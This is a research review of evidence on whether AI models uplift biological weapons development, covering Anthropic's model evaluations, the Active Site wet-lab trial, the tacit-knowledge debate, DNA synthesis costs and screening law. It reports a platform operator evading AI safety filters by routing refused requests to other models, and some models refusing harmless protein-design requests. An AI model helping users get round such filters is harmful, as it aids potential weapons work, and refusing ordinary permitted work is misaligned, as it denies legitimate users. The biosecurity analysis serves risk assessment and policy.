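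If the 18 points were equally difficult and errors at each were independent, an average of 6.6 critical failures would mean a 0.03% chance of a protocol with none. An average of 4.3 would mean a 0.7% chance, and an average of 1.8, the level Anthropic set in advance as notable, would mean a 15% chance. These percentages are only illustrative because real errors tend to cluster, but they show that the chance of a protocol with no critical failures can stay tiny through several model generations and then rise quickly. A person who can test and correct a plan also does not need to get everything right the first time.

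Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe of their own design. Expert graders judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. In some cases the AI's responses had added detail to an unworkable idea but no criticism of it. The trial had no control group working without AI, so it did not measure uplift.

Later models brought no clear breakthrough on such tasks. For the Claude Mythos 5 card of June 2026, Anthropic formed five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In September, biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which indicates that it saves an expert meaningful time. Experts who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5. Reviewers found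 that some numbers were guesses and some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Tests with a beneficial goal had different results. In June, six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, designed a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the six teams included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three teams without one outscored all three that had one, on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams took 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence that AI might replace scarce expertise.

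When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. The samples are tiny, and neither exercise measures uplift directly because every team had AI. Still, the results suggest that a trained biologist with AI can come close to matching specialists in a neighbouring field, at least on paper.

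Anthropic uses two thresholds to judge its models. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the second if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic is unsure whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the first, but applies safeguards as if it did. It concludes that the model does not cross the second, citing its weak original ideas, poor judgement and mistakes that only experts would catch. This conclusion relies heavily on the opinions of a small panel of experts that Anthropic chose.

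### Five cases with unclear intent

Trials cannot show whether anyone is using AI for biological misuse outside a test. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. All of the scientists reached Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it.

| Research | Claude's part | Why the purpose was unclear |
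|---|---|---|
| Making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application; Claude later helped edit research documents | Could help vaccine research, but a military institute was to carry out the work |
| How an animal virus adapts to mammals | Study planning, data analysis and editing, using only Anthropic's weakest models | Could help detect a natural pandemic threat early |
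| How a family of viruses disables immune defences | Drafted an entire grant application in about an hour | Focused on weakening the virus, though the knowledge could serve the opposite aim |
| A database of venom molecules and software to improve them | Helped develop both | Aimed at painkillers and other medicines, but also covered molecules that paralyse |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and progress reports | Mostly presented as medical, but the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions vague |

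Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. People can often use the same biological knowledge to make a medicine or a weapon, and scientists may not know the purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Someone who openly tells an AI model about a plan to kill people is probably not very sophisticated, so looking for stated intent will tend to miss the more capable actors.

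The amount of help varied widely. In the second case, Anthropic judged that Claude had given mainly clerical help, because the company's filters had kept the researcher from using stronger models. In the third, the AI wrote the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. Writing a grant application is still far short of making a weapon, and none of the cases shows that Claude enabled an experiment that would otherwise have failed.

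The five cases are also a selected sample, which Anthropic presents as examples of difficult judgements. A separate 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Novices may be missing from the five cases because Anthropic designed its filters mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons.

These filters worked less well against the scientists. They blocked little of the work on venoms and toxins because it involved new compounds with plausible medical uses. In the first case, the scientists reached Claude through a platform whose operator returned within days of a ban and sent refused requests to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

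As AI weakens the built-in barrier of scarce expert knowledge, Anthropic is to some extent replacing it with a rule on access. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

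Vetting does not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download, but developers can still train them to refuse. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across several kinds of harm, and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

### Experts or novices?

One view is that experts will gain dangerous abilities first and deserve the most attention. They already have most of the skills they need, so AI has fewer gaps to fill, and they can ask better questions. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the experts' gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward.

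This appears to conflict with the finding that novices did better when they deferred to AI, but the difference is probably due to the tasks. When a question has a definite answer and the AI is usually better than the user, overruling it lowers the score. A long plan gives the AI many chances to be wrong, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin the plan. Some experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people may simply fail to notice its errors outside their own field.

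However, AI may make more difference to competent biologists who lack one speciality than to the most accomplished experts. The crop exercises point in this direction, but the plans for biological attacks do not, because they still had critical gaps. The most accomplished experts in Anthropic's exercises could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, so AI mainly saved them time. Something other than knowledge, such as having no wish to do harm, must usually hold such people back.

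The case for worrying about novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 people have the relevant specialist training and 30 million have some scientific education, and that one person in a million in each group wants to cause mass harm. That gives 30 dangerous novices and, on average, 0.03 dangerous experts. If each novice were 1,000 times less likely to succeed than an expert, the two groups would pose the same total risk. Doubling the novices' chance of success would raise their share of the risk from half to two-thirds.

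But the number of novices matters only if they have some real chance of success. If biologists with doctorates cannot write a protocol without fatal errors even when using an unrestricted model, a novice presumably has very little chance of doing so. Zhang and colleagues show that more people can now get expert answers, but an attacker would need more than that. They do not settle whether the gain extends to physical laboratory work.

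Novices and trained scientists also call for different rules. Vetting can keep anonymous novices away from the most capable models, but it offers less protection against a trained scientist with harmful aims, who may have the credentials needed to pass. Anthropic could not determine the intent of the five groups of users even after reading their work, and a programme that approves people in advance would have less evidence.

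## Does hands-on laboratory skill still hold novices back?

Zhang and colleagues found that novices could answer many more expert questions with AI than with the internet alone, but did not ask them to carry out an experiment. Laboratory biology also takes steady hands, the ability to notice when a sample has gone wrong, and a sense of what to try next. Much of this is tacit knowledge. If lacking it is what holds novices back, better answers from a chatbot will change little. One large trial has tested this in a working laboratory, and researchers disagree about what its result means.

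### The Active Site trial

From June to August 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the eight-week trial whose cost and staffing METR described. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Of the 153 participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet.

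Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of practice in the main laboratory techniques. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods, equipment and materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked.

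The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial tested the skill barrier rather than the developers' rules. The scientists who graded the samples did not know which group had produced each sample.

The tasks stood in for the work of making a virus, but used harmless materials. Three of them were "core" tasks, and the main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing all three. The table combines that outcome with the rates for single tasks from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

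| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). None of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant either, although the one for keeping cells alive came close (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average.

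Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives an expected share of about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group completing all three. The actual shares were several times higher, so the same few people must have tended to succeed at more than one task, partly because participants had to succeed with the cells before they could attempt the virus. Even so, average success rates are a poor guide to what the most capable novices can do, and those novices matter most for a risk estimate.

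AI seems to have helped people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. This count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a group that is ahead at one step will usually still be ahead at the next. In a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

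Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed with the cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that novices needed to see how to do things and could learn some of this without a teacher in the room.

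### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

When very few people succeed, a useless tool and a moderately useful one can produce the same result. Before the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that wide. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and the internet group's success rate was about a third of the forecast.

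Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, or 6.6%. Given that result, at least 13 of the 77 people with AI, or 17%, would have had to succeed for the benefit to be statistically significant. Because luck affects how many people succeed in any one trial, the true success rate with AI would have to be higher than 17% for a trial to usually reach that threshold. For an 80% chance of a significant result, a common standard, AI would have had to raise the success rate from 6.6% to a little over 20%. The trial could therefore reliably detect only an effect that roughly tripled the number of successes.

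Hong and colleagues reached a similar result in their own calculation. The trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

Detecting smaller effects on the main outcome would take far more people. The figures below come from the standard approximation for comparing two percentages, again with an 80% chance of a significant result. The trial's stricter test would need slightly larger groups.

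| True effect of AI | Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as many successes | 20% | About 80 |
| Twice as many | 13% | About 250 |
| 1.4 times as many | 9% | About 1,300 |

The results are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the number of successes to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6 (95% confidence interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62). The trial is reasonable evidence against a very large effect but hardly any evidence against a doubling.

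A single task gives more information when about half the participants succeed. But even on the cell task, where 55% of the internet group succeeded, a trial of this size could reliably detect only a rise to about 74% or more, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had chosen in advance. The best guess is that AI gives a modest benefit, but it may give none.

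The result still surprised most forecasters. Before it came out, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
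| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, though the comparison is rough because there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

Forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision seems right, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

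Other features of the trial could have hidden some of AI's benefit. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the rules forbade them to study the subject outside the sessions. According to METR, outside developers could also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have used one to suggest what was wrong.

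Other features of the study made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, particularly DNA assembly. They also kept the tasks separate, so participants never had to use what they had made in one task for the next. Even the nine people who completed all the core tasks had not shown that they could set up a laboratory or run a whole project.

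### Smaller and unpublished studies

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had a similar purpose but only ten participants, all employees with no laboratory experience. Each had two attempts at getting harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, a three-day task. Five could use the internet and o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, while the other five had only the internet.

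| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These numbers are far too small to show an effect. If AI made no difference, half of such trials would still show a gap in its favour at least as large as the one after two attempts. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the scores of both groups.

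The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early tests they used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, expecting beginners to prefer it to text, but people found it distracting. One of its instructions was to press a red button on equipment that had none, a mistake that novices would struggle to catch. The text version avoided that problem, but its long answers slowed people down. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests using large trials to find where AI helps or fails, then turning those findings into tests that researchers can run on every new model.

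The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, is more worried. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, stated that the odds of writing a feasible plan for recreating a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also found that the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at advising on experiments that had gone wrong. Both results come from tests of written work. AISI checked some AI-written plans in a laboratory and found them workable, but that does not show that a novice could have carried them out.

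AISI has also run laboratory studies with novices. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI's conclusion that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", meaning tasks that involve handling liquids and living material. Some of Active Site's novices also succeeded at hard tasks, both with and without AI. AISI had not published the detailed results when it released its report, so it is unclear how much AI contributed to its novices' success.

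### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

In November 2026 researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, published a second analysis of the Active Site data. They read participants' conversations with the AI models and their laboratory notebooks. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans concentrate on the DNA task, the only one on which the AI group did worse than the internet group. Before doing any bench work, participants had to make some choices that required only a computer, and AI ought to have been most useful there.

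In the original count, 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials. But many of them had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 of the 56 went on to succeed, the original count had suggested that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle.

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
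|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 |
| Asked for any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So only 29 of the 56 people began the bench work with a choice that could have succeeded. The success rate at that stage was as high as 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted. Many of the failures happened before the bench work, and in the transcripts, the AI models often gave incorrect advice.

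By a rough calculation, the AI group would have had about 25 successes if all 60 people who asked for materials had received good advice and 41% of them had then succeeded. That is a 32% success rate, compared with 18% for the internet group, so AI would have appeared clearly useful on this task instead of slightly harmful.

This is an optimistic upper bound, because people who made good choices on the computer may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the others would have failed anyway. Their published counts also cover only the AI group, so they do not show whether people without AI made the same mistakes as often. Of the 29 people who started with a workable choice, 17 still failed for lack of bench skill, even with harmless materials and unlimited attempts.

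The reanalysis matters most for predicting the effect of newer models, which can give novices better advice but don't improve their manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they answer badly worded questions much better. Some of the apparent built-in skill barrier was therefore a fault in the mid-2025 models, and that fault has been fixed on the points tested. Nobody has yet shown that novices who receive the better advice succeed more often.

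### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The argument about hands-on skill and advice is part of an older one about what makes biological weapons difficult to develop. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that access to technology and instructions was never the main obstacle. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she observes that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new biological technology would make expertise unnecessary.

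Her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union. One institute designed two biological weapons and sent detailed instructions and samples to other sites for production. Staff at those sites could not make the weapons until the designers came to help. One plant, in Kazakhstan, took five years to achieve production. Visiting scientists had to work beside the local staff to fill gaps in their knowledge, and adapting the process to the plant took three further years of experiments. The staff were professionals with state funding, and their written instructions were better than anything a novice could get from a chatbot.

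Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to one person, who may not know that one of their habits is essential. Some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up, because no member has all of it. How an organisation works can also help or hinder learning, and covert programmes tend to hinder it because secrecy keeps people apart. Each stage of a weapon's development needs different skills, and all the stages have to fit together. In her view, studies of whether AI helps with an early stage overlook most of the difficulty.

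The journalist and researcher Abi Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biologists learn everyday laboratory work by apprenticeship, through repeated failure beside someone more experienced. A novice whose experiment fails may not find out why for weeks. Her example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Its attempt to spread a disease from a rooftop harmed nobody because the group had made mistakes at several stages.

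SecureBio's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and co-authors, October 2026) accepts that expert judgement is hard to acquire but argues that it protects the public less than many people assume. The paper objects to treating all laboratory know-how as one barrier and divides it by how long it takes to learn.

| Skill | Estimated time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
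| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

These are judgements rather than measurements, made by a group with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. In support, Jia and colleagues note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical subjects in 2022, and that about 7,500 students enter an international engineering biology competition each year. These figures show that many people can learn the basics, though most of them had teachers.

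In a 2025 paper summarised in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argue that analysts can break tacit knowledge down into separate abilities, and that AI can give guidance on each one in words. Their leading example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who learned enough chemistry from the internet to build a bomb. They consider what he did more complex than routine work with viruses.

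Breivik's case shows that a determined person can learn demanding practical work without a teacher, but it is less informative about biology. Olvera points out that living contaminants multiply, so a tiny lapse can ruin a culture, while a chemist can usually ignore a trace of impurity. Breivik also succeeded without AI, which is evidence that this kind of barrier was already low for a persistent person, not that AI lowered it.

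Aum Shinrikyo is equally weak evidence for the other side. A reader who had worked with DNA replied to Olvera that the cult was unusually incompetent and that ordinary coordination is enough for most of the work she describes. Each side has one case that suits its argument, but neither case shows how often people with similar resources would succeed.

### Where the two sides disagree on fact

Both sides think that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years to learn, and the three years of experiments in Kazakhstan fit SecureBio's estimate for adapting a procedure to a new place. They disagree about whether an attacker needs those abilities. Jia and colleagues state that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. Ouagrham-Gormley holds that a weapon requires the full range of skills, from production to delivery. They differ partly because they have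 different scales of harm in mind, since the Soviet programme was trying to equip an army.

They also differ over whether written advice can replace a colleague in the lab. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices cannot judge whether AI's instructions are right, and that even perfect instructions do not confer skill. Transcripts from the Active Site trial support her first point, because many participants followed bad advice. That point weakens as models give more reliable advice, because users have less need to judge it, but her second point applies however good the model is.

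The trial partly supports both sides on that second point. More than half of the internet group kept human cells alive without a teacher or AI. Hong and colleagues call this much higher than expected for a task that people usually learn from a mentor, although their sample-size calculation had assumed 53%. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks. That result does not contradict SecureBio's view, because the sessions totaled 156 hours, or about four full-time weeks, which is at the short end of the time that Jia and colleagues think a beginner needs.

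A more decisive trial would last several months, use current models, and add a third group working with an experienced human mentor. If much of the necessary skill can be learned only by working side by side with another person, the AI group should fall well behind the mentored group even when the AI's advice is correct. If SecureBio is right about basic skills, the gap should close within weeks or months.

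The trial would also need to test whether participants can combine the stages. Some could start every stage with good materials supplied by the organisers, as the Los Alamos researchers suggest, while others would have to use what they had made in the previous stage. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, many people who can pass each stage separately will fail when they must combine them. No ethical trial could include a dangerous product, large-scale production or delivery, so the history of real programmes will remain the main evidence about those.

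The answer affects which rules are worth having. If integration is the main difficulty for an attacker, rules can make it harder. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls force covert programmes to buy equipment from many sources, and that the pieces may not work together. Even the threat of an inspection has led programmes to stop work, move equipment or destroy stocks. She regards restrictions on AI as a poor first response. If basic skills are enough, limiting what AI models will explain and controlling access to materials matter more.

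### Evidence on the 2026 models

No published trial appears to have put novices in a laboratory with a 2026 model, so the most recent direct evidence concerns AI that is more than a year old. Newer tests examine only the models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, September 2026), a different test from LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' actual decisions. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next step. One-sentence hints improved the results enough to suggest that the agents had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it unprompted.

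That weakness is close to what SecureBio calls expert judgement, and a novice would struggle to supply the missing hint. But the projects were in drug discovery and genomics, where nobody knew the answer beforehand. Someone repeating a documented procedure needs less of this judgement. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw laboratory data, which is closer to what a beginner would find difficult. OpenAI designed it because tests built on images chosen for scientific papers can miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work.

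Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat of the Active Site trial would find. The median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. They answered before the reanalysis showed how much bad advice had contributed to the failures. They had also been slow to see how far AI would fall short in 2025, so their forecasts deserve only modest weight. If the forecasts are right, another trial with about 76 people in each group would probably find no significant difference between them.

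The forecasters also said in advance that if 25% of people succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. So a fivefold increase in laboratory success would slightly more than double the estimated risk. The forecasters evidently think that other factors, such as motive, materials and the later stages of an attack, would still stop most attempts.

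No one has published a controlled trial of AI's effect on trained biologists' laboratory work either. METR considers such studies essential but harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. Trained biologists are better at catching AI's errors, so they may gain the most from AI in the laboratory, and even a large, well-run trial of novices would not measure that gain.

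## Is access to synthetic DNA and automated laboratories limited by cost or by rules?

Active Site's participants worked in a stocked laboratory. Anyone working alone would have to obtain DNA, equipment and bench space, but companies now sell or rent all three.

DNA synthesis means building DNA from scratch, with chemicals or enzymes, to match a sequence written on a computer. A biologist who wants a particular gene can order it online and receive it by post, instead of finding an organism that carries it and extracting the gene. A benchtop synthesizer is a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A cloud laboratory is a set of automated instruments that a company runs for customers who send instructions over the internet and get back results.

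| What someone can buy | What it replaces | Where a check can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA by post | A natural sample, and the skill of extracting a gene from it | When the supplier receives the order |
| A benchtop synthesizer | The DNA supplier | When the manufacturer sells the machine, and at each job if the machine needs approval to run |
| Time in a cloud laboratory | Equipment and much of the manual work | When the operator accepts the job |

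None of these replaces a whole project. The customer still has to know what to ask for and what to do with it afterwards.

### What DNA costs

Rob Carlson maintains the best-known record of DNA synthesis costs. He published his first price curves in 2003 and updated the record again in synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), drawing partly on price surveys. He wrote in synthesis.cc's *time for new cost curves 2014* (2014) that prices had stopped falling steeply, even though people often cite his curves as proof that DNA is getting exponentially cheaper.

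Prices for synthetic genes have continued to fall slowly. Carlson's archived post *On DNA and Transistors* gives a reported 2014 price of $0.34 per base pair (one "letter" of double-stranded DNA), though he doubted that figure. In August 2026 the median advertised price was $0.11, according to BioBricks (2026), whose index covers four suppliers with prices from $0.07 to $0.15. If both figures are accurate, the price fell by about two-thirds in 12 years, or 9% a year, and a gene of 1,000 base pairs would have cost $340 in 2014 and $110 in 2026. The real fall may be smaller, because the 2026 figures are starting prices for simple sequences and some extras cost more.

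The industry's economics help explain the slow pace. Carlson observed in synthesis.cc's *dna synthesis cost data* (2022) that the price per base fell about as fast as demand grew, and suppliers often sold DNA for less than it cost to make. If the price halves while orders double, a supplier does twice the work for the same revenue, which leaves little to invest in cheaper methods. A large new market could change that, and Carlson thinks the most likely one is storing computer data in DNA.

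At about $100, a gene is no longer too expensive for a student or a small group, so halving the price again would make little difference to who can buy one. Cost still matters for large projects, and it is a more serious obstacle to owning a synthesizer or building an automated laboratory, but renting time in a cloud laboratory avoids most of that expense. For an ordinary DNA order, the limit is now whether the supplier agrees to sell.

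### How screening works

Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also check that the customer is a real person or organisation with a legitimate use for the order. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions, refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

Screening is a rule, and without it suppliers could ship any DNA to anyone who paid. It works only because most people cannot make long pieces of DNA without a supplier or a machine. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls screening a critical point of control because synthesis is the stage at which a digital design becomes physical material. DNA is therefore the clearest example of a mixed barrier, one that is partly physical and partly a rule. The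 difficulty of producing fissile material would stop a small group even without guards, but synthetic DNA has become so cheap that the rule is now the main limit on access.

The screening rule began as a voluntary practice. After scientists built a virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, private organisations developed screening software, and in 2010 the US government issued its first guidance, which was also voluntary (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, set common standards so that a customer refused by one member could not simply go to another.

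Government interest has since grown quickly. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count three federal actions on screening in the 12 years to 2018 and 18 in the four years from 2022. They also note that companies in the industry support binding requirements, which is unusual. One reason is that screening benefits everyone, but the supplier pays for the staff and software and may lose customers to competitors who skip the checks and can therefore charge less and deliver sooner.

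### What the law requires in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no general law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires every DNA supplier to screen its orders.

| Place | What applies now | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A federal policy, being phased in, for buyers with federal life sciences funding; screening is voluntary for sales to everyone else | Two bills in Congress would cover the whole market |
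| European Union | No EU-wide law; national rules differ or do not exist | The proposed Biotech Act would bind all sellers and manufacturers; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance, published in October 2024 | Ministers are considering legislation |

Under a US policy the White House issued on November 5, 2026, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must use approved suppliers when ordering synthetic DNA or RNA or buying a benchtop synthesizer. The suppliers must screen orders through a verified system, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers largely vouched for themselves under a 2024 framework, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will now set the standards and test the screening systems, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for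 Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The penalties fall mainly on buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to police their purchases, but the requirements don't take full effect until October 2027.

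Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are outside the policy. About 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to write binding regulations. Neither it nor a similar House bill has become law.

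The US policy's history also shows how easily such a rule can lapse. The 2024 framework was based on an executive order that the next administration withdrew, which put the framework's standing in doubt. A new order in May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, but the White House missed that deadline by 15 months. A future president can revise the new policy too, and NIST's duties under it depend on funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time.

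Euronews (2026) reported in June that no European law regulated these purchases. The European Commission proposed one in December 2025, partly because national rules were "divergent or absent". Its Biotech Act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to carry out screening, whoever the customer is, and would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. If it passes in that form, it will cover the private buyers whom the US policy leaves out.

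The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers checks on sequences and customers, and extends to benchtop machines, but it is voluntary. A UK government policy paper describes the added risk from wider access to synthetic DNA as small. Officials have nevertheless become more worried about AI's part in that risk, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), and one option under discussion in August was to write screening into existing law.

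### What AI and robots can now do

Screening matters more if AI can help a user get all the way to a DNA order that is ready to make. RAND tested this in *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (Brady, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) summarises. The researchers gave AI agents based on eight models simulated controls for a benchtop DNA synthesizer and asked them to design DNA for a harmless protein that glows green and for part of a virus.

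Models released before GPT-5 consistently made a small mistake that would have stopped the DNA from fitting together. The three newest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reliably produced designs that met every criterion, including expert review. The researchers tested one design for the harmless protein in a laboratory, using DNA designed by an agent running on o3, one of the older models. People made the DNA and put it into bacteria, which glowed green under ultraviolet light. The agent's written laboratory instructions needed only minor changes.

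Four of the eight models refused every request that involved the virus. Two of them also refused about half the requests for the harmless protein, which is a heavy burden on legitimate users. RAND warned against counting refusals as effective protection, since the researchers had not seriously tried to overcome them.

The test covered only one method of assembling DNA, and the researchers chose some of the components in advance. It is good evidence that AI can design DNA for a machine to make, which previously required training in molecular biology. It provides much less evidence about whether an untrained person could do the laboratory work that follows.

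A second study, OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), looked at whether AI can improve that laboratory work. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, asked GPT-5 to make cloning more efficient. Cloning is a routine procedure that puts a piece of DNA into bacteria so that they copy it. GPT-5 proposed changes, scientists tried them and uploaded the results, and GPT-5 used the best results to propose more changes. The scientists answered its clarifying questions but gave it no other guidance.

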